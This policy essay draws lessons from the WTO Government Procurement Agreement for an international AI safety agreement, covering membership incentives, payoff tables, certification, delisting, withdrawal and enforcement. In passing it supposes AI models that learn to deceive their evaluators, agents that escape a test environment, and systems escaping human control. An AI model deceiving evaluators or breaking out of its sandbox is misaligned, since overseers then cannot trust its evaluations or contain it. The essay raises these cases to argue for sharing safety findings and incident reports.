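Dorvia will apply to join only if membership offers something it cannot get from outside. The GPA offers access to the other parties' government contracts, which a party can deny to outsiders and, in particular sectors, even to a fellow member. Members of an AI agreement would have less to bargain with, because outsiders would also benefit from the safety it provides.

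### How parties withhold contracts from each other

The GPA forbids discrimination between parties only in covered purchases, and a party's schedule can open a purchase to firms from one country but not another. The EU's 2012 schedule includes the companies that supply drinking water but excludes American suppliers from their contracts. It also excludes Japanese suppliers from railway contracts. When a French water company buys pumps, a Swiss manufacturer can therefore have a right to bid while an American one has none.

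Exclusions like these put pressure on the other side to open its market. In a bilateral agreement that took effect in 2019, Japan agreed to drop a safety clause that had kept European firms out of much of its railway purchasing, and the EU opened part of its own railway purchasing to Japanese firms. Anderson and Müller (2017), in *The Revised WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)*, consider the right to make such exclusions crucial to both the 1994 agreement and the 2012 revision. The drawback is that the schedules follow no common pattern, which has made coverage harder to negotiate, according to scholars whom Lian cites.

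Governments can also disagree about whether to judge comparable access by the type of market opened or by how much their own firms could sell there. Arvania and Dorvia would have a similar argument if Arvania listed two leading developers and Dorvia listed a single small developer.

The non-application clause, Article XXII:14, goes further because it removes all obligations between two parties. A government can use it only when one of the two is joining, so neither can use it in a later dispute. The treaty that created the WTO has a similar clause. El Salvador, which then recognised Taiwan's government, used that clause when China joined in 2001, and both countries' obligations to other members stayed the same.

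### Whether membership changes what governments buy

For some countries, the GPA provides the only access they have to another party's government contracts. When the United States, Mexico and Canada renegotiated their trade agreement during Trump's first term, they left Canada out of the new version's procurement rules. Corvaglia and Shingal point out in *Government Procurement in Twenty-First Century PTAs* that Canada then had only the GPA to rely on for American contracts. The value of this access depends on whether governments buy more from other parties' firms as a result, and economists have reached different conclusions about whether they do.

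Chen and Whalley (2011), in *The WTO Government Procurement Agreement and Its Impacts on Trade*, studied trade among 20 OECD countries, 17 of which were parties to the GPA by the end of the study period. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and then looked for extra trade between GPA members. Their estimates imply that membership raised imports by about 9% for goods and 38% for services, and exports by about 36% for goods and 328% for services.

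The gap between the import and export estimates is a reason to doubt them. The data cover only trade among the 20 countries, so one country's exports are another's imports and the two estimates should nearly match. Only Korea and Hungary joined the GPA during the period, and the services data begin after Korea joined. Any before-and-after comparison for services therefore depends on Hungary, which joined the GPA by entering the EU in 2004, when many other barriers to its trade also fell. The study also measures all trade, most of which does not involve a government buyer.

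A later study, Mulabdic and Rotunno's *Trade Barriers in Government Procurement* (2021), looked at public purchases directly, using estimates of what public administration, schools and health services in 62 countries bought, and from where, from 1995 to 2015. GPA membership was associated with about 35% more cross-border public purchases of services, after allowing for EU membership and other trade agreements. Private trade in services showed no clear change, which suggests that the result reflects more than general trade growth. But public purchases of foreign goods were about 16% lower. The increase in services also started from a very low base, since by the model's estimate governments bought almost a thousand times as much in services from domestic suppliers as from foreign ones.

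Rickard and Kono (2013), in *Think globally, buy locally*, found that the GPA did little to stop governments favouring domestic firms. They reasoned that if governments favour domestic firms more than private buyers do, a country's imports should fall as its government spends more. They found this pattern, and neither the GPA nor other procurement agreements weakened it much. They argue that this is because officials can discriminate in ways nobody can prove, for example by writing a technical requirement that only a local firm meets. In a European Commission survey, 46% of firms said that local preferences strongly influenced contract awards, but none could produce concrete evidence.

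Studies of individual contracts are more favourable. *Does the WTO Government Procurement Agreement Deliver What It Promises?* (Taş, 2018) analysed more than three million European tenders from 2006 to 2016 and found that the GPA made a foreign winner more likely and single-bidder contracts less common. The agreement may also help in a crisis. *The WTO Government Procurement Agreement as a Commitment Device* (Dengler and Hoekman, 2018) reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, members' public sectors had a higher import share than those of non-members.

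*Do Procurement Agreements Work?* (Fronk 2014) examines US federal contracts, mainly from 1996 to 2010. Countries with a procurement agreement won 174% more large contracts in the United States than countries without one. This figure combines the GPA with America's bilateral agreements, so it does not isolate the GPA's effect. The amounts were small, since foreign firms received only about 4% of federal contract spending in 2010. When a new partner joined, American firms' share did not fall, but the average share of countries without an agreement did. The partners' gains therefore seem to have come largely from countries without an agreement.

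The GPA probably leads governments to buy somewhat more from foreign firms, mainly in services, but nobody knows how much more, because governments that already want open procurement are more likely to join and the data are poor. Only about a fifth of the detailed procurement agreements that Corvaglia and Shingal discuss require governments to collect and report statistics. We can also learn little from this evidence about whether governments would keep promises to restrain their own developers, because a ministry saves money by buying from a cheaper foreign firm, while a developer that delays a training run loses time to its rivals.

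Mulabdic and Rotunno also found that the trade agreements with the largest effects on public purchasing were those with rules on transparency, such as publishing tenders and statistics. Firms from any country can read a published tender, so even in procurement, some of the most useful rules may have benefits that members cannot withhold from non-members.

### Market access and restraint with three developers

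Suppose three countries each have one frontier developer. Arvania has Tarn, Dorvia has Kestrel, and Corland has a new company, Selby. If one country opens its government's AI contracts to another country's developer, the developer's country gains 4 points from the extra business. The country opening its contracts loses 1 point, because some of the money would have gone to its own developer. Two countries that open their contracts to each other therefore each gain a net 3 points.

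| Countries that open their contracts to one another | Arvania | Corland | Dorvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arvania and Corland | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Dorvia gains 6 points by joining and none by staying out. If it stayed out and the pattern in Fronk's data held here, it would even lose some business to Tarn and Selby. If Arvania and Dorvia later quarrelled, they could close their contracts to each other, and each would still have 3 points from its arrangement with Corland.

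Now suppose the agreement requires safety tests that delay each training run. A country that applies them to its developer loses 4 points, but the lower risk of a disaster is worth 3 points to every country, including that one.

| Countries that apply the tests | Arvania | Corland | Dorvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arvania only | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Arvania and Corland | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

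Every country prefers universal testing to none. But once Arvania and Corland have joined, Dorvia gets 6 points by staying out and only 5 by joining. Arvania and Corland have the same temptation, since a country that drops the tests saves 4 points and loses only 3. The two countries cannot take away Dorvia's 6 points without making their own developers less safe.

The result depends on the numbers. If Arvania thought that testing Tarn reduced its own risk by 5 points, it would require the tests even without an agreement. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether they need a treaty to make testing worthwhile.

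The gains from a limit on training might follow a different pattern. Suppose each country loses 4 points by accepting the limit and gains 9, but gains them only if all three keep to it. If all three join, each comes out 5 points ahead. If Dorvia stays out, Arvania and Corland lose 4 each and Dorvia gets nothing, so Dorvia has a reason to join unless being the only country without a limit is worth more than 5 points to it. It might well be worth more in a race for a technology that could give one country a lasting military advantage.

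International lawyers make a similar distinction. In the 1950s Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted reports on treaty law for the International Law Commission, distinguished two kinds of treaty. In the first, each state owes its duties to the others individually. In the second, each state's performance depends on everyone else's, and his main example was disarmament. Joost Pauwelyn's *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations* (2003) argues that most WTO obligations are bilateral, because trade always goes from one country to another. A WTO member's promise to lower a tariff is in effect a bundle of separate promises, one to each other member.

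An AI agreement would contain some benefits that a member could withhold from particular members and some that it could not. Arvania could send notice of Tarn's next run to Corland and not to Dorvia, so an exclusion like the EU's or a clause like Article XXII:14 would work for notices. But if Arvania paused Tarn's run, Dorvia would benefit along with Corland.

### Benefits that only members receive

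Arvania and Corland can still make membership attractive by adding a benefit that outsiders do not get. In the safety-test example, it would have to be worth more than 1 point to Dorvia. More generally, a country is better off joining if

*B* > *c* − *b*,

where *B* is the value of the members-only benefits, *c* is the cost of restraining its own developers, and *b* is how much that restraint reduces the risk to the country itself. If stricter tests cost each country 8 points instead of 4, the benefits would have to be worth more than 5. Yet even at that cost, all three countries would be better off with universal testing than with none.

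The economist William Nordhaus reached a similar result for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In a model of 15 regions, voluntary agreements achieved very little because each region did better by leaving the cuts to others. Nordhaus then let members charge outsiders a uniform tariff on all imports. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract most regions when members had to charge $25 for each ton of carbon dioxide, but high participation was much harder to sustain at $100 a ton. This suggests that modest benefits could support notification and testing in an AI agreement, while a strict cap would need very large benefits.

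Another advantage of small tariffs in Nordhaus's model was that the countries imposing them gained. Withholding chips or computing power would instead cost members money, so outsiders might doubt that they would do it for long.

| Benefit reserved for members | Value to Dorvia | Cost to members of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High, unless Dorvia can make or smuggle them | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for Dorvia to develop its own |
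| Computing capacity in members' data centres | High if Kestrel is short of chips | Lost rent and the work of checking customers' identities |
| Access to members' markets for AI | High if Kestrel has many foreign customers | Less choice and possibly higher prices |
| Shared safety findings | Moderate | A greater chance of an accident at Kestrel |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | Months saved when Kestrel launches a model | Very little |

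Safety findings are the worst of these to withhold. If Selby discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive their evaluators, Corland should want Kestrel to know. Members could withhold findings that would also help someone build a more dangerous model, but they should share most warnings about accidents with everyone.

Mutual recognition is the most promising place to start. Suppose Arvania, Corland and Dorvia each require eight weeks of testing before a model goes on sale. If each accepts only its own results and the tests take place one after another, Kestrel waits 24 weeks to sell in all three countries. If they all accept one evaluation, it waits eight. Members could easily deny an outsider this shorter wait, though the wait would matter only to a developer that wanted to sell its model abroad.

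About 30 governments already accept one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Since 2014, however, they have generally done so only for the less demanding levels of evaluation. They may be even more reluctant to rely on a foreign evaluation of an AI model that could help someone build a weapon.

Access to chips would be a stronger incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making them, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. It also proposes using chips as an incentive within countries, by letting a company accumulate a large number only if it accepts oversight. But the proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power. If dangerous models come to need less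 of it, countries would lose less by giving up imported chips.

### Certifying countries

An agreement needs a way to decide which countries qualify for its benefits. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each country's regulation of AI met international standards. Participating governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

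Aviation shows how this can work. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the US regulator found that Mexico met the standards again. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, however safe, so all of them had a reason to want a better regulator. An AI developer might similarly press its government to pass the law needed for certification.

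A ban on goods made with AI would be much harder to enforce. Customs officers can identify a Mexican aircraft but cannot tell whether a designer used an uncertified model to improve a car part. A ban on selling the models themselves would be more practical.

Poorer countries could reasonably object that an agreement they did not write was coercing them. A government might also pass a model law to keep its access to chips and then do little to enforce it. Members could limit both problems by asking each country only for rules that fit the AI activity in its territory. A country with no large data centres might qualify by agreeing to report any that it builds, while one with a frontier developer would have to show that its inspectors could enter the developer's premises.

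Trade law would probably allow some restrictions of this kind. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the United States had applied the ban, because it had demanded essentially the same rules as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and tried harder to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. An AI agreement should therefore accept different laws that achieve the same result, and offer certification to any country on the same terms. Restrictions meant to protect members' developers from foreign competition would be much harder to justify.

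The most serious objection to restrictions is that they could create a rival bloc. If Dorvia and its allies could supply one another with chips, cloud computing and customers, they would lose less each year from being cut off by members. They would also have less contact with the members' evaluators, and might come to see safety rules as a weapon against them. This is a particular danger with China, which already distrusts the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Members would do better to offer recognition and computing capacity first, and reserve chip restrictions for countries that refuse even to report their largest training runs.

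### Duties that do not need every leader

Some parts of an AI agreement would become more useful with each new member but would still work if a country stayed out. With common evaluation standards, for example, each new member brings testers and methods and adds another market where a developer can use the same evaluation results. Incident reports also become more useful as more members share them. If Tarn warns the others that its agents have found a way out of a widely used test environment, Selby can fix its own before the same thing happens there. If Dorvia stayed out, the members would not receive Kestrel's warnings, but they would still receive each other's.

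Members need not worry much about outsiders copying their standards. Anderson and Müller argue that governments may lose little by extending the benefits of an agreement on customs procedures to non-members. A country gains from running its ports efficiently even if countries that offer nothing in return also benefit. Likewise, Arvania gains from better tests even if Dorvia adopts them without joining.

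Limits on training depend much more on who is missing. Suppose an outsider is seven months behind the members, Finke's figure for China, and keeps advancing at the same speed. A year-long pause would leave the members five months behind, while delaying one training run by two months for safety tests would leave them five months ahead. They could therefore begin testing without the outsider, but beginning the pause without it would be a large risk. If they delayed four runs in succession by two months each, however, and never made up any of the time, the outsider would overtake them.

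## Changing the list and leaving the agreement

An agreement could start with every leading developer on its lists and still lose some of them later, because a party might take a company off its list or leave the agreement. The GPA allows both and gives the other parties different rights in each case.

### From notice to removal

Article XIX of the revised agreement covers every change to a schedule, from correcting a name to removing a ministry. A party that wants to make a change first notifies the GPA committee. If it wants to remove a body because government control or influence over that body's covered purchases has effectively ended, it must supply evidence of this. For any other change, it must describe the likely effect on the agreed coverage.

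The other parties then have 45 days to object, and must give reasons for any objection. If none of them objects, the change takes effect. If one does object, it consults with the party making the change, which may offer compensation, for example by listing another body. If that party revises its proposal, it must notify the committee again.

When consultations failed, the revised agreement at first let the party make its change after 150 days. Any party that had objected could then withdraw "substantially equivalent coverage" from that party alone, on 30 days' notice. If Arvania had removed its ports from its list, Corland could have closed its own ports' contracts to Arvanian firms while keeping them open to Belmoran firms.

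The WTO Committee on Government Procurement's *Decision on Arbitration Procedures Pursuant to Article XIX:8 of the Revised GPA* (2016) changed this in June 2016 by bringing a dormant part of Article XIX into effect. Either side can now refer an objection to arbitrators, normally three, between day 45 and day 120. If nobody does, the change can take effect after 130 days, and the objectors lose their right to withdraw anything in return. An objector could previously wait until day 150 and retaliate, but now it has to take part in an arbitration to keep that right.

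The change cannot take effect until the arbitration is over. The arbitrators have 90 days from their appointment to report, or 120 if they alter the timetable. When a government argues that it no longer controls a body, they decide whether that is true. For other changes, they decide whether the schedule still offers a comparable level of coverage and, where appropriate, how much compensation the party owes. If they leave compensation open, a party can ask them for a second ruling. A government that ignores the result can still make the change, but objectors that took part in the arbitration can then withdraw coverage of their own, in line with the ruling.

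The arbitrators have little to guide them. Article XIX also requires the committee to adopt criteria for judging when government control has ended and for calculating compensation, but the committee appears never to have done so. The 2016 decision refers to both sets of criteria as still to come, and the WTO's collection of GPA decisions includes the arbitration rules but no such criteria. Djaghe's December 2025 account of the committee's overdue tasks does not mention the criteria, but it gives examples rather than a complete list.

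### Thirteen years to remove three railways

Japan broke up its national railway in 1987 and gradually sold several of the companies that replaced it. In August 2001 it notified the other parties that it wanted to remove three of these companies, East Japan, Central Japan and West Japan Railway, from its Annex 3. The EU objected on 1 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 October 2014*. Two other parties objected but had dropped their objections by 2006. By that year Japan had sold all its shares in the three companies, according to The Japan Times (2014). The EU maintained its objection for another eight years.

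The EU could block Japan from removing the three rail companies because the 1994 agreement, which then applied, set no date after which Japan could go ahead regardless. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2014)539* (2014) explains that when Japan negotiated its 2012 schedule, it left the companies off the list but added a note that they would remain covered until the EU withdrew its objection. The EU had reason to keep them covered, since they made up 60% of the Japanese rail market, according to Europolitics' *EU Japan FTA Rail industry vigilant*.

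The EU finally withdrew its objection in October 2014, during talks on a trade agreement, after Japan confirmed that it would significantly revise the railway safety clause. Japan later agreed to drop the clause. So a bargain over market access ended the dispute, and nobody ruled on whether the government still influenced the companies.

The EU also reserved its position on the missing criteria. It wanted to keep open whether government influence has ended when a privatised company faces no competition. Lian's proposal raises the same question about competition. If the parties disagree about this, that disagreement may help explain why they have not agreed on criteria.

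A later case went much faster. Japan sold its shares in a fourth company, JR Kyushu, in October 2016 and announced on 7 November that the GPA no longer applied to the company's purchases, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *JR Kyushu removed from WTO government procurement framework after IPO*. The same legal test can take weeks or more than a decade to apply, depending on whether another party expects to gain by objecting.

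### When an AI developer should come off the list

If an AI agreement used the test of government control, a party could remove any private developer from its list. Arvania's government never controlled Tarn, so it could list the company and ask to remove it the next day, with good evidence that it met the test. The other parties might reply that Arvania's law on training gives it influence over Tarn, but Arvania could then pass the test by repealing the law.

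The other parties mainly need to know whether Tarn still trains frontier models. The agreement could let Arvania remove the company once it has stopped, provided that Arvania can show three things:

- Neither Tarn nor any affiliate has trained a model above the threshold in the past two years, and neither has such a run in progress.
- Tarn no longer owns or rents enough chips to complete such a run within six months.
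- Tarn has deleted its earlier frontier models, transferred them to a listed company, or agreed to keep protecting them from theft.

The second condition exists because a long gap between training runs can look like retirement. Evaluators could check whether a company meets this condition against the cloud companies' records. A two-year wait would be a small burden on a company that had really changed its business, since it would have no large runs to report.

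If a listed company merged or moved to another member, its entry would transfer under the rules for successors and handovers. A move to a country outside the agreement would not be a ground for removal. Adding a company should be much easier than removing one. The GPA uses the same procedure for both, but in an AI agreement the other parties would rarely have a reason to object to a new name, so an addition could take effect at once.

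### Medicines and a change of policy

A government may also want to reduce its coverage when nothing about the listed body has changed. In August 2020 President Trump ordered that certain essential medicines and "critical inputs" be made in the United States. That November his administration notified the WTO that it would remove them from U.S. GPA coverage, according to Inside Trade's *U.S. seeks to cut essential medicines from GPA-covered products at WTO*. The proposal covered more than 300 medicines and medical devices. It was apparently the first to remove products rather than entities, as Grier (2020) noted.

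Most of the other parties objected. In early February 2021, the new Biden administration supported the proposal by supplying figures on the purchases it would affect. Djaghe reports that eight parties, including the EU, Canada and Japan, then invoked arbitration. They did so around the end of March, close to the 120-day limit (Monicken (2021), *WTO members refer objections to U.S. GPA modification to arbitration*).

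On 16 April the United States withdrew the proposal with immediate effect. It told the other parties that it was still reviewing its procurement policy and wanted to work with them on securing medical supplies, according to MFAT's *US withdraws proposed modification on medicines, medical devices, and critical inputs* (2021), a New Zealand government report. The withdrawal avoided possible retaliation and what would have been the first arbitration under the 2016 rules (Inside Trade's *U.S. withdraws push to exempt essential medicines from GPA coverage*).

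The timing suggests that the prospect of arbitration helped, although a new administration might have changed course without it. Either way, the procedure kept the old coverage in place long enough for a second government to reconsider the first one's decision. An AI agreement would benefit from a similar delay, because a newly elected government might want to free its developers from the agreement's limits before it had heard the reasons for them.

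But the arbitrators' test of comparable coverage would be wrong for AI. Arvania could offer to list two small developers in exchange for removing Osprey, and by some measures its coverage would be comparable. The other parties would still be exposed to whatever Osprey trained. An AI agreement should therefore not allow a government to remove a developer from the list by offering something else in return.

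### The deadlines beside a training run

Suppose Arvania notifies the other parties that it is removing Tarn for reasons of policy, and Tarn starts a large training run the same day. For illustration, the main stage takes 90 days and the later stages another 60, though runs vary a good deal. The table applies the GPA's deadlines and assumes each step of any arbitration takes as long as the rules allow.

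| Day | Under the GPA's rules | Tarn's training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arvania gives notice | First run begins |
| 45 | Removal takes effect if nobody has objected | Main stage half finished |
| 60 | Arvania would be out of the agreement if it had given notice of exit instead | Main stage two-thirds finished |
| 90 | Consultations continue | Main stage ends |
| 120 | Last day to invoke arbitration | Later stages half finished |
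| 130 | Removal can take effect if nobody has invoked it | Later stages two-thirds finished |
| 150 | Last day to appoint arbitrators | First model finished; second run begins |
| 270 | Last day for the arbitrators' report | Second run in its later stages |
| 330 | Last day to ask for a ruling on compensation | Third run under way |
| 450 | Last day for that ruling | Third model finished |

Translation, or an extension that both sides agree to, could delay the last few dates further. Tarn could finish three models before the arbitrators decided what its removal was worth.

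The slow procedure would do no harm while Tarn remained covered, because each run would still have to meet the safety conditions. A quick removal would be more dangerous. If nobody objected by day 45, the conditions would lapse halfway through the main stage, just as the model was becoming more capable. The agreement should therefore keep every run under its conditions until the run ends, even if the developer leaves the list first. It would also need to count later training of the same model as part of that run, or Tarn could declare the run finished early and resume training the next day.

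The table also shows that a party can leave the whole GPA in 60 days but needs at least 130 to remove one entity if another party maintains its objection. This matters little for procurement, because if a government left, its firms would lose their GPA rights to bid for contracts in all the other parties' markets. Under an AI agreement, a government with only one developer might find it easier to leave than to argue over removing that developer from its list.

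### Responding without releasing another developer

Withdrawing equivalent coverage works fairly well in procurement because the effects fall mainly on the two parties. If Arvania removed Osprey from an AI agreement, Corland could not respond in the same way, because exempting its own developer, Selby, from the safety tests would put every member at risk, including Corland.

The earlier example of three countries with safety tests shows how this could spread. If Arvania stops testing, it goes from 5 points to 6 and the others each fall from 5 to 2. If Corland stops in response, Arvania and Corland get 3 each, while Dorvia, which has kept its promise, falls to −1. Dorvia can do better by stopping too, which leaves all three countries with 0 points.

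The prospect of ending up there might stop Arvania from removing Osprey. Corland's threat would also be believable, since Corland gains a point by carrying it out. But the threat would fail against a government that expected to win the race or doubted the tests were worth anything. If it failed once, the agreement might not survive.

| Response to Osprey's removal | Cost to Arvania | Effect on the other members |
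|---|---|---|
| Corland releases Selby | A less restrained rival | Another developer trains without safety conditions |
| Members stop accepting Arvania's evaluations and renting computers to Osprey | Lost sales and less computing power | Some lost business |
| Members suspend Arvania's vote and its access to confidential notices | Less influence and information | Less contact with Arvania's officials |
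| Osprey returns to the list automatically when it plans another large run | It cannot free Osprey while it remains a member | They keep the protection if Arvania enforces the rules |

Automatic listing should come first. The presumption already suggested for new companies would apply to Osprey too, and a change of policy would not justify leaving it off the list. Removing Osprey's name would then achieve nothing unless Osprey had stopped training frontier models.

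If Arvania refused to apply the rules to Osprey, the other members could withdraw benefits, beginning with recognition of its evaluations. They could limit this to Osprey and exempt Tarn, which would give Tarn a reason to lobby for a settlement. Withdrawing benefits would have little effect on a company that sold nothing abroad and had its own chips.

Suspension needs careful wording, because it can mean either losing privileges or escaping duties. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications it owed Russia under the treaty. Each side then knew less about the other, but the United States kept its deployed forces within the limits. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withhold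 notices from Arvania while keeping their own developers under the safety conditions.

A cap on training is harder to preserve. If Osprey exceeded it and began to pull ahead, the other members might not be willing to hold their own developers back for long. They could agree in advance that the cap may rise only by a collective vote, only as far as Osprey's largest run, and without affecting the duties to give notice and admit evaluators. They would lose much of the restraint they had wanted but keep enough of the agreement to rebuild it.

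### Leaving altogether

A party can leave the GPA for any reason or none. Under Article XXII:12, its withdrawal takes effect 60 days after the WTO's Director-General receives written notice. Once notice is given, any party can ask for an immediate meeting of the committee.

The United States has considered using this right at least twice. President Trump came close to withdrawing in 2020, according to Djaghe. The 2025 trade policy report recommended changing the agreement or leaving it. Since that report, his administration has tried to get some of what it wants through separate deals. In February 2026, for example, Taiwan agreed to stop its central government from buying covered goods and services from most countries that have no procurement agreement with it. South Korea, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and North Macedonia made similar but less specific commitments. Djaghe reported in April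 that none of the deals had taken effect.

In September, the White House published its order on Canadian goods as *Restoring Reciprocity in Government Procurement* (2026). According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement*, the order tells officials to identify Canadian items that they can remove from federal purchasing "where warranted and consistent with applicable law", which is less than a complete ban. In the memorandum, the White House complains that American commitments under the GPA cover more than $280 billion a year in federal purchases. The United States does not appear to have given notice of withdrawal by early December 2026. It has used the possibility of leaving to bargain with other parties, and a country with several leading AI developers could do the same.

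Finke recommends a longer notice period of four months for an agreement that caps training compute, and would let a party leave only because of extraordinary events. Many security treaties have a similar condition, although the government that wants to leave usually decides for itself whether the condition is met.

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | 60 days | None |
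| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | None, but the treaty ended for everyone |

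(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. A member that noticed would want to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre is about four months, so a longer notice period could keep the member bound by the agreement while its rival caught up. In a study that Finke cites, about 28% of the 86 agreements have notice periods of four months or less.

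The estimate is reasonable for a member worried about an outsider, because the outsider would still need time to train its model after finishing the building. It is less useful to the members that stay. Arvania already has data centres, so Tarn could prepare its data and software during the four months and start an unrestricted run the day after they end. The notice would mainly give the others time to negotiate and decide which benefits to withdraw. They could reasonably want longer, but a government that believed it was losing a race might break the agreement rather than wait a year.

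Four months is a sensible compromise if contested removals take less time. Limiting the whole removal procedure to 90 days, including any arbitration, would take away the incentive to leave the agreement just to avoid that procedure. Arvania should stop receiving confidential notices on the day it announces its departure, but should keep admitting evaluators until its last covered run has finished. It should also have to continue protecting any secrets it learned as a member.

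The agreement must also specify what happens when a government cancels its notice of withdrawal. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was ending the suspension and would be out of the treaty the next day. Many governments still dispute whether that was valid. Under an AI agreement, a party that cancels its notice and later decides to leave should have to give the full four months' notice again.

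### A fixed first period

Finke would also give the agreement a first term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the cap could safely be relaxed. These would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A government might accept a strict cap more readily if it knew the cap would not last forever.

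Five years is a long time to leave the thresholds unchanged, however. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as assumed earlier, it would drop by a factor of 3^5, or 243, over the first term. By the end, a run of 10^25 operations could produce a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^27 at the start. The schedule for revising the thresholds should therefore be separate from the term of the agreement, because the parties would have to revise them much more often.

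Finke points out that a known end date could also lead companies confident of expiry to spend the final months preparing to expand. Tarn might build data centres and save its best ideas for the day after the cap ends. Capability could then increase much more suddenly than if there had never been a cap.

Under Finke's plan, one government could apparently end the agreement immediately by refusing an extension at the end of the fifth year. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada gives its parties more time if they disagree. It runs for 16 years from 2020, with a review after six at which all three can agree to extend it. In July 2026 the United States declined, but the agreement remains in force while they negotiate (Law360's *US Not Renewing USMCA, But Deal Still In Force For Now*). Lawder (2026), in *US declaration to exit USMCA to start a decade-long countdown*,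 describes the effect as a ten-year countdown to the agreement's end.

The parties could avoid this by holding the vote at the end of the fourth year and choosing different defaults for different duties. A cap would expire after the fifth year unless they renewed it, because few governments would accept an indefinite limit that they could not vote down. Safety conditions, outside evaluation and notice of training runs would continue unless two-thirds of the parties voted to end them. A government that disliked those duties could still leave the agreement on four months' notice, but it could not end them for everyone else by refusing to renew.

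## How breaches would be found and answered

A party can also stay in an agreement and break it. In procurement, losing bidders do much of the checking.

### How a losing bidder enforces the GPA

Suppose Arvania's health ministry buys hospital scanners, and a Corland manufacturer loses the contract despite bidding less than the winner. The manufacturer knew about the contract because the ministry had to advertise it. Under Article XVI of the WTO agreement, the ministry must explain on request why it rejected the manufacturer's bid and what made the winning bid better. Within 72 days of the award, it must also publish the winner's name and either the contract's value or the highest and lowest offers it considered.

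If the manufacturer thinks the explanation is wrong, it has at least 10 days to bring a challenge to Arvania's independent review authority under Article XVIII. The authority can suspend the purchase while it considers the case, but it may weigh the public interest when deciding whether to do so. Arvania can limit any compensation to the cost of preparing the bid or bringing the challenge, so the manufacturer may not get the contract even if its challenge succeeds.

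Governments can also take disputes to the WTO under Article XX, but they rarely do. The Korean airport case appears to be the only one since 1996 to have ended in a panel ruling on the GPA. The panel issued its report more than 14 months after the United States requested consultations. In 1997 the EU and Japan complained about a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for doing business with Burma. They suspended their case after an association of American companies won a ruling against the law in a US court, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2000.

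The WTO route has since become weaker. WTO members started 13 disputes in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*. But the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case undecided, unless both sides have accepted another form of appeal.

Article XX:3 limits how the winner of a dispute can retaliate. If Arvania ignored a ruling about its scanners, Corland could close some of its own contracts to Arvanian firms, but it could not raise tariffs on Arvanian wine. In a dispute about wine, neither country could retaliate by suspending the right of the other's firms to bid for contracts.

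Governments have less evidence of breaches when no company complains. The parties must report yearly statistics on covered contracts within two years, but *Government Procurement*, a February 2017 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found serious gaps in them. The latest American figures at the time were for 2010. The United States reported everything its states had bought, including purchases the agreement did not cover. Canada reported nothing for its provinces, and neither Canada nor Japan reported purchases by utilities and similar bodies. The parties also disagreed about what key terms meant. They have had a work programme on statistics since 2014, but Djaghe reported in December 2025 that the committee had published only a handful of documents from all its work programmes.

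### What is missing when the activity is a training run

Developers don't advertise training runs the way governments advertise tenders, and the closest equivalent to a losing bidder is a rival developer. If Tarn secretly skips two months of safety tests, Osprey may lose customers to it. But Tarn, unlike a ministry dealing with a losing bidder, does not have to explain itself to Osprey. Osprey might become suspicious if Tarn released a model sooner than its declared runs could have produced one, or if Osprey hired engineers who had worked on the model. If Tarn used the model only internally, Osprey might never notice.

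An AI agreement could still let rivals take evidence to an independent authority in the listing state. The authority would have to dismiss weak complaints quickly, because Osprey could file them to slow Tarn down.

Late proof is also less useful for AI training than for procurement. A court can compensate a supplier years after a breach, but once Tarn has trained a dangerous model, anyone who steals it can copy it within hours. A panel as slow as the one in the Korean case would report far too late. The agreement therefore needs other sources of evidence, and someone with the power to act on it before a breach is proved.

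### Who could supply the evidence

Developers would first have to declare their own training runs. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the advance report of a run would include the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but others can check it. If they find a false figure, they can establish a breach without having to show that the model is dangerous.

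Outside evaluators can determine what a model can do and whether Tarn met the safety conditions at the agreed points. They can test only the models Tarn shows them, so they cannot rule out a secret second training run.

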